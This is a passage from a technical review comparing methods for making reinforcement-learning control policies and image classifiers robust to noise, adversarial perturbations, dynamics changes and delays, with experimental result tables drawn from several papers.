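On Ant, worst-case training alone lowered the return at every setting, and adding the smooth critic more than made up the loss. But much of that gain was present even with nothing changed, and the smooth critic did not reduce the share of return lost as the changes grew. Under the largest changes, policies with a smooth critic kept 60% of their return, compared with 63% for both other methods.

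Cartpole gives better evidence of robustness because all three methods start with equal scores. Under the largest changes, most of the gain comes from worst-case training, and smoothing adds 24 points. At a 48% change, however, worst-case training alone does worse than plain PPO, and the entire recovery comes from adding the smooth critic.

These results depend on ε. Chen and colleagues report that smoothing improved on worst-case training at every distance in the grid for ε up to 0.005. That holds for Ant but not for Cartpole, where at ε = 0.005 the return under the largest changes was 143 with the smooth critic and 318 without it. On Ant with ε = 0.007, worst-case training alone had a return of 469 in the unchanged environment, compared with 6,942 when a smooth critic was added. The clearest benefit of the smooth critic is therefore to keep worst-case training from collapsing. Whether it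 would help ordinary PPO is an open question, because no policy in the comparison was trained with the smooth critic but without worst-case training.

#### On a quadruped

The next test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Chen and colleagues added or removed up to 4.5 kilograms at the torso and varied friction between 0.4 and 2.5 times its normal value. They also estimated how sensitive each policy was to its input while the robot trotted. For the two gaits, each cell shows the reward in the unchanged simulation and the lowest mean reward under the largest changes.

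| Training | Policy sensitivity | Bounding | Trotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.7 | 11.3 → 9.0 | 15.2 → 12.4 |
| Combined method, λ = 0.00005 | 52.8 | 13.5 → 6.8 | 15.8 → 11.2 |
| Combined method, λ = 0.0001 | 49.5 | 10.0 → 6.4 | 15.2 → 12.0 |
| Combined method, λ = 0.001 | 47.7 | 14.2 → 3.1 | 12.6 → 10.8 |
| Combined method, λ = 0.01 | 41.1 | 13.5 → 9.1 | 15.7 → 11.7 |

Smoothing the critic also smoothed the policy, but much less. At λ = 0.01, the critic's sensitivity fell by 97% and the policy's by 28%. The smoother policies were not reliably more robust. With the weakest penalty, the combined method beat PPO in both gaits under small and moderate changes. Under the largest changes, PPO beat every setting of the combined method when trotting and all but one when bounding. The policy with the best reward for bounding in the unchanged simulation lost more than three quarters of that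 reward.

Chen and colleagues count seven wins over PPO in eight comparisons, but that count uses the best λ for each comparison. Using a single λ for both gaits gives at most six wins. A designer has to choose λ before knowing what the robot will carry, so the lower count is more relevant.

The real robot carried an extra 2 or 4 kilograms at three commanded speeds. The combined method changed its actions less from step to step in all six tests but followed the commanded speed more closely in only three. With 4 kilograms at 1 metre per second, it reduced the speed error from 0.67 to 0.53 metres per second. At 0.8 metres per second, it increased the error from 0.52 to 0.58. Smoother motor commands are useful in themselves, but in these tests they did not reliably help the robot follow the commanded speed under load.

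### Sudden commands

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the Go2 with a different kind of change: abrupt commands to move in another direction. Their method, L2C2-v2, repairs the earlier L2C2 penalty. To choose the nearby state for its comparison, L2C2 moves each reading by a random fraction of the amount by which it changes before the next step. Three faults had weakened the penalty:

- Its weight falls as the largest of these random fractions rises. With 50 readings the largest averages 0.98, so the weight was nearly always close to its minimum.
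- The measure of difference between two action distributions had an upper limit. Where the policy reacted most sharply, the measure levelled off and gave training almost no gradient to follow.
- Training averaged the penalty over all states, so a few rough places barely counted.

The new version corrects the weight, uses a measure with no upper limit and prioritizes the states with the largest penalties. In ten trials on the real robot, with a pause between commands, it followed the commanded speeds about as well as the policy without a penalty, but with less joint movement, less torque and softer landings.

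Kobayashi and Yamanaka then removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed. With the ordinary policy, the robot lost its balance and fell, while with the smoothed policy it kept up. They show this in a video and give no number of trials or measure of error, so it is weak evidence of how often the robot would stay up with the smoothed policy.

A policy that responds very little to its input would ignore new commands as well as errors. L2C2 largely avoids this problem because it shifts only readings that change from one step to the next. Commands usually stay constant for many steps during training, so the penalty seldom restrains the policy's response to a new one.

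The robot more likely stayed up because its gait was steadier. Kobayashi and Yamanaka say that under the ordinary policy, the robot had little sideways margin before it lost balance. A gait with softer landings and less wasted movement may leave more room for a sudden correction. That would fit the explanation based on simple behaviour. TERL, which rewards predictable actions, likewise had its largest advantage when mass changed.

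### When the image changes naturally

Robustness to one kind of observation error may not carry over to another. Korkmaz (2023) found that agents trained against worst-case pixel errors can do worse under natural visual changes. This may be partly because natural changes can be much larger. If training allows an error of 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel of an 84-by-84 image, the whole error has a Euclidean length of at most 0.33. Brightening the scene by a tenth of the range produces an error of length 8.4, far larger than any in training.

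Size explains why such training might not help, but not why it would do harm. The harm may come from a change in how the network detects objects. A network can measure a pixel's brightness directly or compare it with a neighbouring pixel's. A worst-case error of size ε in each pixel changes the direct measurement by ε and the comparison by 2ε, so training against such errors favours the direct measurement. But a brighter scene changes the direct measurement and not the comparison, so the training would have removed the cue that resists a change of lighting.

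### Training against wrong actions

In theory, robustness looks more likely to transfer from action errors to observation errors than the other way round. If a smooth policy has Lipschitz constant L, an observation error of size δ changes its action by at most Lδ, so a policy that tolerates any action error of that size also tolerates the observation error. Tolerating observation errors doesn't guarantee that a policy tolerates pushes, because a push moves the robot even if the policy barely reacts to changes in its observations.

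*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) trains policies against an adversary that either takes over completely with probability α, like a sudden shove, or mixes its own action ā into the policy's action a at every step, so that the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā. The mixture resembles a change of mass. On the pendulum, increasing gravity from 10 to 12 acts like an extra torque of y, the sine of the lean angle. With α = 0.1 and a torque limit of 2, the adversary can produce this torque up to a lean of at least 11 degrees if the policy is pushing against the lean.

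In most of the simulated tasks, both kinds of training beat the baseline algorithm, DDPG, on robots with unfamiliar masses and on the unchanged robot. On an inverted pendulum, training with sudden takeovers by an adversary did worse than the baseline, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the task. Exploration may account for some of the gains, since takeovers improved results on Hopper even when the agent had no other exploration noise.

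The results of a later test conflict with the gain in clean return. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared this training with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and with their own method, OA-TD3. OA-TD3 trains a second critic to estimate the return under the worst action errors of limited size, and the policy learns from both critics. It has no separate adversary network. The table shows the return without disturbance and under the paper's strongest attack on the actions.

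| Task | TD3 | Method of Tessler and colleagues | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The older method had a lower clean return than TD3 on all four robots, although Nie and colleagues report the better of its two versions for each test. The stronger baseline may explain part of the disagreement with Tessler and colleagues. OA-TD3 raised the clean return on every robot, so training against wrong actions need not lower it. Random action noise again poorly predicted the worst case. On Ant, plain TD3 kept 98% of its return under random noise but only 13% under the strongest attack. All these tests disturbed only the actions, so they don't show whether OA-TD3 would also cope better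 with a heavier robot or a faulty sensor.

### Testing one policy in several ways

To measure how far robustness carries over from one type of disturbance to another, researchers need to test the same trained policies against several types. *Robust Gymnasium*, by Gu and colleagues, provides tasks for this, with disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics. The tests of VERONICA and TERL did something similar on a small scale.

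A large benchmark may cover only one family of disturbances. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated control tasks. Their attacks target the agent's choice of action, its estimates of value, its internal description of the state or its predictions of what comes next. Attacks on the other parts could do as much damage as attacks on the choice of action, so a smooth policy network would not protect such an agent if attacks can easily corrupt the output of the network that feeds it. But every attack, including the one on predictions, enters through the camera image and leaves the physics of the task unchanged, so an agent that withstood all of them could still fail with a heavier load.

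## Whether the effect holds across tasks and algorithms

If smoothness itself protects a policy, the protection should appear across many tasks and training algorithms, even when the smoothness penalty includes no disturbance. CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), a method from Ahn and colleagues, gives the clearest test. It keeps only the temporal half of CAPS, the penalty on changes in action between consecutive steps, so any resistance to sensor noise is a side effect.

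### From the path to its surroundings

CATS relies on the earlier theorem about states that share a next state, which has a short proof. Let μ(s) be the policy's mean action in state s, and let $L_T$ be the expected squared difference between μ(s) and μ(s′), where s′ is the next state. Now fix s′ and draw two states u and v independently from those that led to it. Write X = μ(u) − μ(s′) and Y = μ(v) − μ(s′). Since X and Y have the same distribution and are independent,

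$$\mathbb{E}\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2 - 2\,\|\mathbb{E}X\|^2 \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2.$$

Averaging over s′ gives $L_S \le 2L_T$, where $L_S$ is the expected squared action difference between states that share a next state.

This lowers sensitivity to noise only if a true state and its noisy reading tend to share next states. In the pendulum simulation, they can share one when the error is in the velocity, but not when it is in the angle. The new angle equals the old angle plus the new velocity times the length of a step, so the next state determines the old angle exactly. The theorem therefore does not cover errors in the angle reading. If the torque is also insensitive to those errors, the reason must be something else, such as the tendency of a network's output to change gradually with its input.

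In continuous tasks, two states rarely lead to exactly the same next state, so Ahn and colleagues estimated $L_S$ by comparing states whose next states were close together. They recorded 10,000 episodes per policy. When they used the four nearest matches, CATS reduced the estimate from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper with PPO, and from 0.253 to 0.028 on Walker2d with SAC.

Adding random noise to the next state inside the penalty made the policies less sensitive on LunarLander and Pendulum but lowered their return. It also puts a disturbed observation back into the objective, so the extra resistance to noise is no longer a side effect.

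### Two robots under noise

Ahn and colleagues trained policies on five tasks (Ant, Hopper, LunarLander, Pendulum and Walker2d) with both PPO and SAC, and repeated each setting ten times. They measured returns under observation noise only on Hopper and Walker2d.

ASAP, one of the methods compared, comes from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. It treats two states as similar if both can follow the same previous state, whereas the CATS theorem pairs states that share a next state. A second output of the network learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and a penalty pulls the actual action towards that prediction.

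The table shows the mean return without noise, then under the strongest noise, with the 95% confidence interval for the second figure.

| Method | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 2,658 → 1,343 ± 251 | 2,656 → 1,114 ± 161 | 3,510 → 1,652 ± 342 | 4,189 → 2,902 ± 751 |
| CAPS | 2,440 → 1,500 ± 386 | 2,856 → 1,063 ± 270 | 3,626 → 2,398 ± 570 | 4,651 → 3,082 ± 1,070 |
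| L2C2 | 2,704 → 1,404 ± 246 | 2,965 → 1,233 ± 307 | 3,342 → 1,554 ± 247 | 4,413 → 3,492 ± 630 |
| ASAP | 2,780 → 1,343 ± 112 | 3,014 → 1,427 ± 241 | 3,754 → 2,079 ± 407 | 4,466 → 2,987 ± 852 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 → 1,228 ± 395 | 2,570 → 1,384 ± 433 | 2,344 → 2,109 ± 505 | 4,419 → 3,692 ± 677 |
| CATS | 3,002 → 1,743 ± 403 | 3,046 → 1,846 ± 262 | 4,071 → 2,427 ± 736 | 4,714 → 3,583 ± 934 |

CATS had a higher mean return than the unregularised policy at every noise level in all four columns. At the strongest noise, though, their intervals overlap in every column except Hopper with SAC. The other methods are less consistent. CAPS gained 746 points on Walker2d with PPO and lost 51 on Hopper with SAC. LipsNet++ fell below the unregularised policy on Hopper with PPO but had the highest return of all on Walker2d with SAC.

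Part of the unevenness may come from tuning. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. With those settings, CAPS did little smoothing on Hopper with SAC. It lowered the smoothness score (higher means rougher) only from 1.507 to 1.235, while CATS lowered it to 0.259. The failure of CAPS there is therefore poor evidence against spatial penalties.

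Ahn and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which changes the sensors, physics and timing at once. They did not test attacks or changes to the simulated physics. The arm had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target and keep it there for a second. In simulation, PPO, CAPS and CATS all succeeded every time. On 36 real targets, plain PPO succeeded 3 times, CAPS 18 times and CATS 26 times. When the arm had to place a cube, PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CAPS in 6 and CATS in 5. Each method had only one policy per task on the real arm, so the large gap between PPO and the smooth policies in the first task is more trustworthy than the gap between CAPS and CATS.

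### Equal smoothness, unequal return

Stronger smoothing can reduce return, so comparing two methods at one setting each can't show whether one is better or just smooths less. Ahn and colleagues therefore trained policies with the temporal penalty alone, with the spatial penalty of CAPS alone, and with LipsNet++, each at several strengths. They then compared the returns of policies whose smoothness scores were within 10% of the same target.

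The returns were similar at moderate smoothness, but the policies with the temporal penalty kept much more of their return at high smoothness. The comparison used no noise, but it still bears on robustness because a policy's return under noise depends on its return without noise. A smoothness score alone can't predict either return.

Comparing policies that are about equally sensitive to noise gives a similar result. On Hopper, CATS and LipsNet++ changed their actions by about the same amount under noise. At the strongest noise, CATS lost 42% of its return with PPO and 39% with SAC, while LipsNet++ lost 35% and 46%. These relative losses are fairly close, as one would expect if sensitivity controlled them. But with PPO, the CATS policies earned 515 points more under noise because they started over 1,100 points higher.

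In other tests, the smoothness score poorly predicts which policies perform better. On Walker2d with SAC, ASAP had the second-smoothest policies without noise, but the rougher L2C2 and LipsNet++ policies earned at least 500 points more than ASAP's at the strongest noise. On the real arm, the CAPS policy had a smoother motor signal than the CATS policy but reached fewer targets.

### Jagged critics

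The methods so far act on the policy. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* that the roughness starts in the critic. In SAC and TD3, training moves the policy's action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate of Q(s, a). If the action that maximizes this estimate changes abruptly from state to state, the policy's action will tend to do the same.

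A simple critic shows how far the top can move:

$$Q(s,a) = M s a - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu a^2.$$

In this example, the critic's value is highest at the action a = Ms/μ, where s is the state, M is how fast the value's slope in the action changes with the state, and μ is how sharply the value curves around its peak. With M = 1 and μ = 4, an error of 0.1 in the state reading moves the best action by 0.025. With μ = 0.1, the same error moves it by 1. Lee and colleagues prove the general version, in which M is an upper limit on the rate of change, μ is a lower limit on the curvature, and the best action has a Lipschitz constant of at most M/μ. A critic that is too flat can therefore make the best action too sensitive to errors in the state, as can one that is too jagged.

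The PAVE method adds three penalties to the critic's training. Two limit how much the critic's slope changes, one under small random shifts of the state and the other from one state to the next. The third applies where the critic curves downwards too little. The proof requires the critic to curve downwards in every action direction. On five of six tasks, ordinary critics did so at only 14% to 47% of visited states, so the bound does not apply to most of the states an ordinary policy learns from on those tasks. PAVE raised the share to at least 64%.

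*POISE* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that combines the two quantities in one penalty. Let g be the change in the critic's slope from one state to the next, and let the matrix B describe the curvature of the hill. The best action then moves by about $B^{-1}g$, and keeping the old action costs about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top B^{-1} g$$

in estimated value. POISE penalises this cost, so a movement of the best action matters only as much as ignoring it would hurt.

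#### Noise

Lee and colleagues tested PAVE with TD3 under noise of up to a tenth of each reading's standard deviation, a fifth of the maximum in the CATS tests. On Walker2d, PAVE's return fell only slightly, from 5,563 without noise to 5,537 with it. The unregularised policy lost only 3%, though Lee and colleagues describe PAVE's stability as remarkable. On LunarLander, both policies lost 17% of their return. PAVE had the higher return throughout because its return was already higher without noise.

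*POISE* retrained the same methods with the published settings and repeated the noise test. The table shows returns without noise and at the highest noise level.

| Method | LunarLander | Hopper | Smoothness score on Hopper, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 214 → 170 | 3,595 → 3,515 | 3.56 |
| CAPS | 236 → 208 | 2,822 → 2,565 | 2.32 |
| ASAP | 208 → 187 | 2,685 → 2,349 | 2.61 |
| PAVE | 252 → 184 | 2,840 → 2,412 | 1.56 |
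| POISE | 240 → 219 | 3,208 → 3,121 | 1.06 |

On Hopper, the roughest policy kept the highest return and lost only 2%, while PAVE lost 15% despite being less than half as rough. On LunarLander, POISE lost 9% and the unregularised policy lost 21%, so smoothness may have helped there. On Walker2d, noise this weak did not noticeably harm any of these five methods.

POISE also gives an example of a policy that is robust only when measured by relative loss. With a single penalty weight for all tasks, instead of one chosen for each, noise reduced its return on Hopper only from 2,672 to 2,670, but that return was still 845 points lower than the rough policy's.

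Chance plays a large part in such rankings. Lee and colleagues report clean returns on Hopper of 3,056 for the unregularised policy and 3,609 for CAPS. The retraining for *POISE*, with nominally the same settings and again five training runs each, reversed the order, with 3,595 for the unregularised policy and 2,822 for CAPS. A difference of a few hundred points on this task is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

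#### Late and repeated actions

The retrained policies were also tested under two timing disturbances, with no further training. When the robot repeated each action for four steps, POISE lost 42% of its return on Hopper and 34% on Walker2d, while every other method lost at least 81% on both.

With a one-step observation delay, the result depended on the task. On Hopper, POISE gained 2%, while the unregularised policy lost 42%. On Walker2d, POISE lost 24% and the unregularised policy lost 19%. Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, was smoother than the unregularised policy on both robots but also lost more.

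This robustness is only partly incidental. Under a one-step delay, the robot applies the action meant for the previous state, and POISE penalises roughly the harm from doing so once. However, the penalty treats every later action as correct. Under a constant delay, every action is late and the errors can compound through the feedback loop, which may be why the penalty did not help on Walker2d.

The temporal penalty in CATS is also closely related to delay, since it equals the squared action error that a one-step delay would cause. Delay is therefore an obvious test, but Ahn and colleagues did not include it.

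### What seems to decide the outcome

The base algorithm matters a great deal. Ahn and colleagues report LipsNet++ results for PPO and SAC, and *POISE* reports them for TD3. Each cell shows the change from the unregularised policy to LipsNet++, without noise.

| Algorithm | Hopper return | Hopper smoothness score | Pendulum return | Pendulum smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,658 → 1,878 | 1.16 → 0.54 | −218 → −671 | 0.47 → 0.55 |
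| SAC | 2,656 → 2,570 | 1.51 → 0.89 | −149 → −148 | 0.98 → 0.69 |
| TD3 | 3,595 → 3,475 | 2.65 → 2.63 | −155 → −154 | 1.90 → 2.24 |

With PPO, LipsNet++ smoothed the Hopper policy but greatly reduced its performance, and it ruined the pendulum policy. With SAC, it smoothed both policies with almost no loss of performance, and with TD3 it smoothed neither. The researchers chose the settings separately in the two studies, which may account for some of the difference.

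*POISE* suggests why SAC and TD3 differ. A TD3 policy is trained towards the single highest point of one critic, which can jump from one ridge to another. SAC trains towards a distribution that covers every good action in proportion to its value, and the mean of that distribution moves gradually even when the highest point jumps. In the same experiments, unregularised SAC policies were smoother than unregularised TD3 policies on five of six tasks, which leaves less roughness for a regulariser to remove. But the critic can't fully explain how smooth a policy is. PPO's critic estimates only the value of states and has no slope in the action, yet in Ahn and colleagues' tests plain PPO policies were rougher than plain SAC policies on Walker2d.

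No single penalty weight suits every task. POISE's return began to fall at a weight of about 0.01 on Ant but had not yet fallen at 0.5 on LunarLander. Increasing the weight gradually can reduce the loss of return. CATS raises it steadily from zero to a final value λ, so the policy learns the task first and becomes smooth later. On Ant with SAC, the unregularised policy had a return of 3,656, compared with 2,572 for a constant weight of λ and 4,251 for the gradual increase. CATS also had a higher return than a constant weight of λ/2, which has the same average strength, in five of six comparisons.

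With PPO, CATS policies were also less sensitive to noise than policies trained with a constant weight of λ/2, by about a fifth on Hopper. But CATS training ends at a weight of λ, and Ahn and colleagues do not report the same measurement for a constant weight of λ. The higher final weight alone could explain the lower sensitivity, even if the gradual start had no effect.

Tasks that need abrupt actions might seem a bad fit for any smoothness penalty. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, nevertheless trained simulated humanoids to do backflips and parkour with a penalty on the whole policy Jacobian, at the same weight for every motion. Their policy computes

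$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t,$$

where the reference motion supplies the joint angles $\hat a_t$, and a network derives the matrix $K_t$ and the vector $k_t$ from that motion. The Jacobian with respect to the character's state is simply $K_t$. The other two terms can change as suddenly as a backflip requires, at no cost in the penalty.

Changing actions abruptly over time is therefore different from responding abruptly to a change in state. A backflip at a set moment needs abrupt changes over time, which a temporal penalty would discourage. Near the point where the best torque changes sign, a pendulum needs a sharp response to small changes in state. A limit on the Jacobian restricts that response, as Barbara and colleagues saw when they set their bound too low. The more common way to make a policy smooth is to add a reward term that penalises changes in action. Xie and colleagues say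 this term needs separate tuning for each task, because training must discover smooth behaviour through random exploration while other rewards compete with it.

The number of inputs probably also matters, since a spatial penalty limits how much the action changes in every input direction, while a temporal penalty does so in only one direction per step. On Ant with SAC, CATS reduced the smoothness score from 2.29 to 0.56 and raised the clean return, while CAPS, L2C2 and LipsNet++ left the score almost unchanged. The penalties were not equally strong, so this comparison is suggestive at best. It also covers only clean return and smoothness, not robustness to noise. The noise tests of CATS, PAVE and POISE used only tasks with 17 inputs or fewer, whereas Ant has over a hundred. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, Ant was the robot on which plain SAC lost most of its return to random noise.

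## What image models show about perturbations never trained on

Most robot studies test only one or two kinds of disturbance, so they show little about where robustness stops. Researchers have tested image classifiers on many more, including noise, blur, fog, warped shapes and altered colours. These classifiers also have far more inputs than most of the robots (a CIFAR-10 photograph is 3,072 numbers), and the methods for smoothing them closely resemble SR²L and SA-Reg.

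### Gradients that people can read

An input gradient shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. It can explain a decision by showing which pixels mattered, and it can guide an attack. In ordinary networks the gradient often looks like random speckle. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that unreadable gradients and vulnerability to attack go together. They revived a penalty from 1992, which adds to the training loss H the term

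$$\lambda\, \|\nabla_x H(y, \hat y)\|^2,$$

where x is the image, y the correct label and ŷ the network's prediction. The penalty is small when no slight change of the image changes the loss much.

They tested it on small images of digits and letters with three attacks. The first changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss, the second steers the prediction towards a chosen wrong class, and the third changes only a few pixels. Under the first two attacks, the penalised networks did well on images computed to fool other networks, but seemed vulnerable to images computed against themselves, which also fooled the other networks.

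Eleven people judged altered digits that had fooled either the penalised network or an ordinary one. On one data set, they found the attacker's target digit the most plausible reading in 16.4% of cases for the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary one. On a second data set the figures were closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%. The penalty may therefore have removed reactions to meaningless speckle while leaving reactions to strokes that turn one digit into another, though the study was small.

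Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, brought the idea to policies that act on images:

1. Train a policy with PPO.
2. Blur a small patch around each pixel and record how much the action probabilities change.
3. Train a second policy to copy the first, and penalise its gradient wherever blurring had at most a tenth of the largest effect.

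In one task, a red agent had to fetch a green object in a small grid. With gradients scaled so that the largest value in each image was 1, the average total gradient fell from 278 to 0 on empty tiles and rose from 56 to 73 on the agent and its target. Xing and colleagues then used four gradient-based methods to attack policies for this task and for a driving simulator. The new policies withstood all four much better than the originals. Copies trained without the penalty were only slightly better than the originals, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement.

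Because of the scaling, the penalty removes many weak reactions to irrelevant pixels rather than limiting the policy's overall sensitivity. An attacker allowed to change every pixel slightly can add up those reactions, so removing them can matter more than weakening the few strong ones. This fits Christie and colleagues' 2026 argument for leaving the response to relevant inputs alone.

However, the penalty can miss sensitivity to small errors. For a policy that takes one of two actions with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the penalty measures sensitivity as |2p − 1| times the gradient of p. This product is zero when p is one half, where a small error most easily changes the choice. All four attacks also followed gradients, which the training had altered, so gradient masking could account for some of the improvement.

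Small gradients alone aren't enough. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have small gradients that also pointed in the same direction as those of a network trained on attacks. When attacks changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, these networks classified 14.3% of the images correctly. Networks trained with a penalty on the whole Jacobian classified only 2.5% correctly, although their Jacobians were smaller and their accuracy on clean images was almost the same. In a test on handwritten digits, Noack and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the target gradients. Networks trained on the scrambled targets had even smaller gradients but were less accurate under attack.

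The method may have copied some of this robustness, because its target gradients came from a network trained on attacks. When the targets came from an ordinary network, the method did worse than the Jacobian penalty.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

If the direction of a network's sensitivity matters, we need to know which directions a given kind of training protects. For images, the answer depends partly on frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and texture.

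Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength. An ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on random noise or worst-case errors did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest.

Their explanation is that noise obscures fine detail first, because natural images are strongest at low frequencies while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely on broad patterns. This should make it more accurate on images with noise or blur, which damage fine detail, and less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast, which change broad patterns. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly,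 averaged over five strengths of each change.

| Change | Ordinary | Noise training | Worst-case training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
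| Lower contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points under shot noise, but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 at lower contrast. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% and lowered accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%. The low-pass filter, which removes fine detail before the image reaches the network, produced a similar pattern with no noise in training. This is good evidence that the loss of fine detail causes the pattern.

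The case against worst-case training is weaker than it looks, because the network trained that way already scored nine points lower than the ordinary network on unchanged images. Reducing the contrast lowered its score by a further 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Only fog clearly lowered its score by more than it lowered the ordinary network's.

The frequency account also fails one direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, as intended, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such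 noise destroys the normal statistics of images. The result is awkward for the smoothness argument, because making the network less sensitive to small errors at the right frequencies made a large, structured change at those frequencies more harmful. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) later proposed a formal measure of a network's sensitivity to different frequencies, in place of such trial perturbations.

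Training on varied image transformations worked better than training on noise. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that its designers chose to improve accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from the mixture, and the remaining transformations still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption they tested.

In another test, they trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, rose from 54% to 90%, but accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Training for the impulse-noise test had included other kinds of noise, so the large gain may have come from learning on similar corruptions. Accuracy in fog also had less room to improve, because the ordinary network already handled fog well.

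### When one set of errors can stand in for another

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known set of errors implies robustness to a larger, unknown one. Let S(x) be the altered versions of image x that the training allows and T(x) a larger set that contains them. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average losses when an attacker picks the worst version from each set. The network first computes internal features h(x) and then classifies them. The spread of the features over a set N is

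$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|.$$

The gap between the two losses cannot exceed a constant times the spread over the larger set:

$$L_T - L_S \le c\,V(h,T),$$

where c limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The proof is short. The worst image in T(x) and the original image both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the spread, and their losses by at most c times as much. The loss on the original is no higher than the worst loss in S(x), which gives the bound.

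During training, nobody can measure V(h,T), because T is unknown. A small V(h,S) is useful only if it forces V(h,T) to be small as well. Dai and colleagues therefore require an expansion function e, which increases from e(0) = 0 without a jump at zero and satisfies

$$V(h,T) \le e\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every set of features that the network could learn.

Suppose S contains sideways shifts of up to one pixel and T contains shifts of up to three. Suppose also that images wrap around at their edges and that shifted images are as common in the data as unshifted ones. The one-pixel sets around three versions of an image (shifted two pixels left, unshifted, and shifted two pixels right) together cover every shift in T, and neighbouring sets share an image. The features can therefore differ across T by at most the sum of the three spreads, so e(v) = 3v satisfies the condition.

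Now suppose T also includes a quarter turn. A network could learn a feature that measures the total strength of horizontal edges. Sideways shifts never change this feature, so its spread over S is zero, but a quarter turn changes it greatly in a picture of horizontal stripes. No function with e(0) = 0 can then satisfy the condition, and no penalty on S, however strong, will make the network less likely to use the feature. The condition would hold again if the network could use only features that a quarter turn leaves unchanged.

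Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for pixel errors of limited size if the features are linear and the network's strongest response to an error is at most a fixed multiple of its weakest. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks because they could respond little to small errors and sharply to larger ones. For each set of errors used in training, they measured the spread in 315 saved networks and found that the spread over the larger set stayed below a modest multiple of the spread over the smaller one. These tests compared only sets of pixel errors.

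Their method combines training on attacks with a penalty on V(h,S). In the main experiments, h is the output of the whole network, so the penalty closely resembles that of Shen and colleagues. The difference is that it compares two altered inputs with each other instead of comparing an altered input with the original. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR-10 before and after they added the penalty. Each attack in the last four rows could also use the errors from training.

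| Test | Trained on ℓ2 errors | Trained on ℓ∞ errors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.5 → 85.2 | 82.8 → 72.9 |
| Same attack as in training | 66.7 → 67.4 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| ℓ2 errors up to 1 | 34.7 → 40.7 | 24.9 → 24.4 |
| ℓ∞ errors up to 12/255 | 6.4 → 13.4 | 28.1 → 33.7 |
| Warped images | 0.8 → 34.4 | 4.4 → 18.6 |
| Worst of all the attacks tried | 0.3 → 11.8 | 2.5 → 12.6 |

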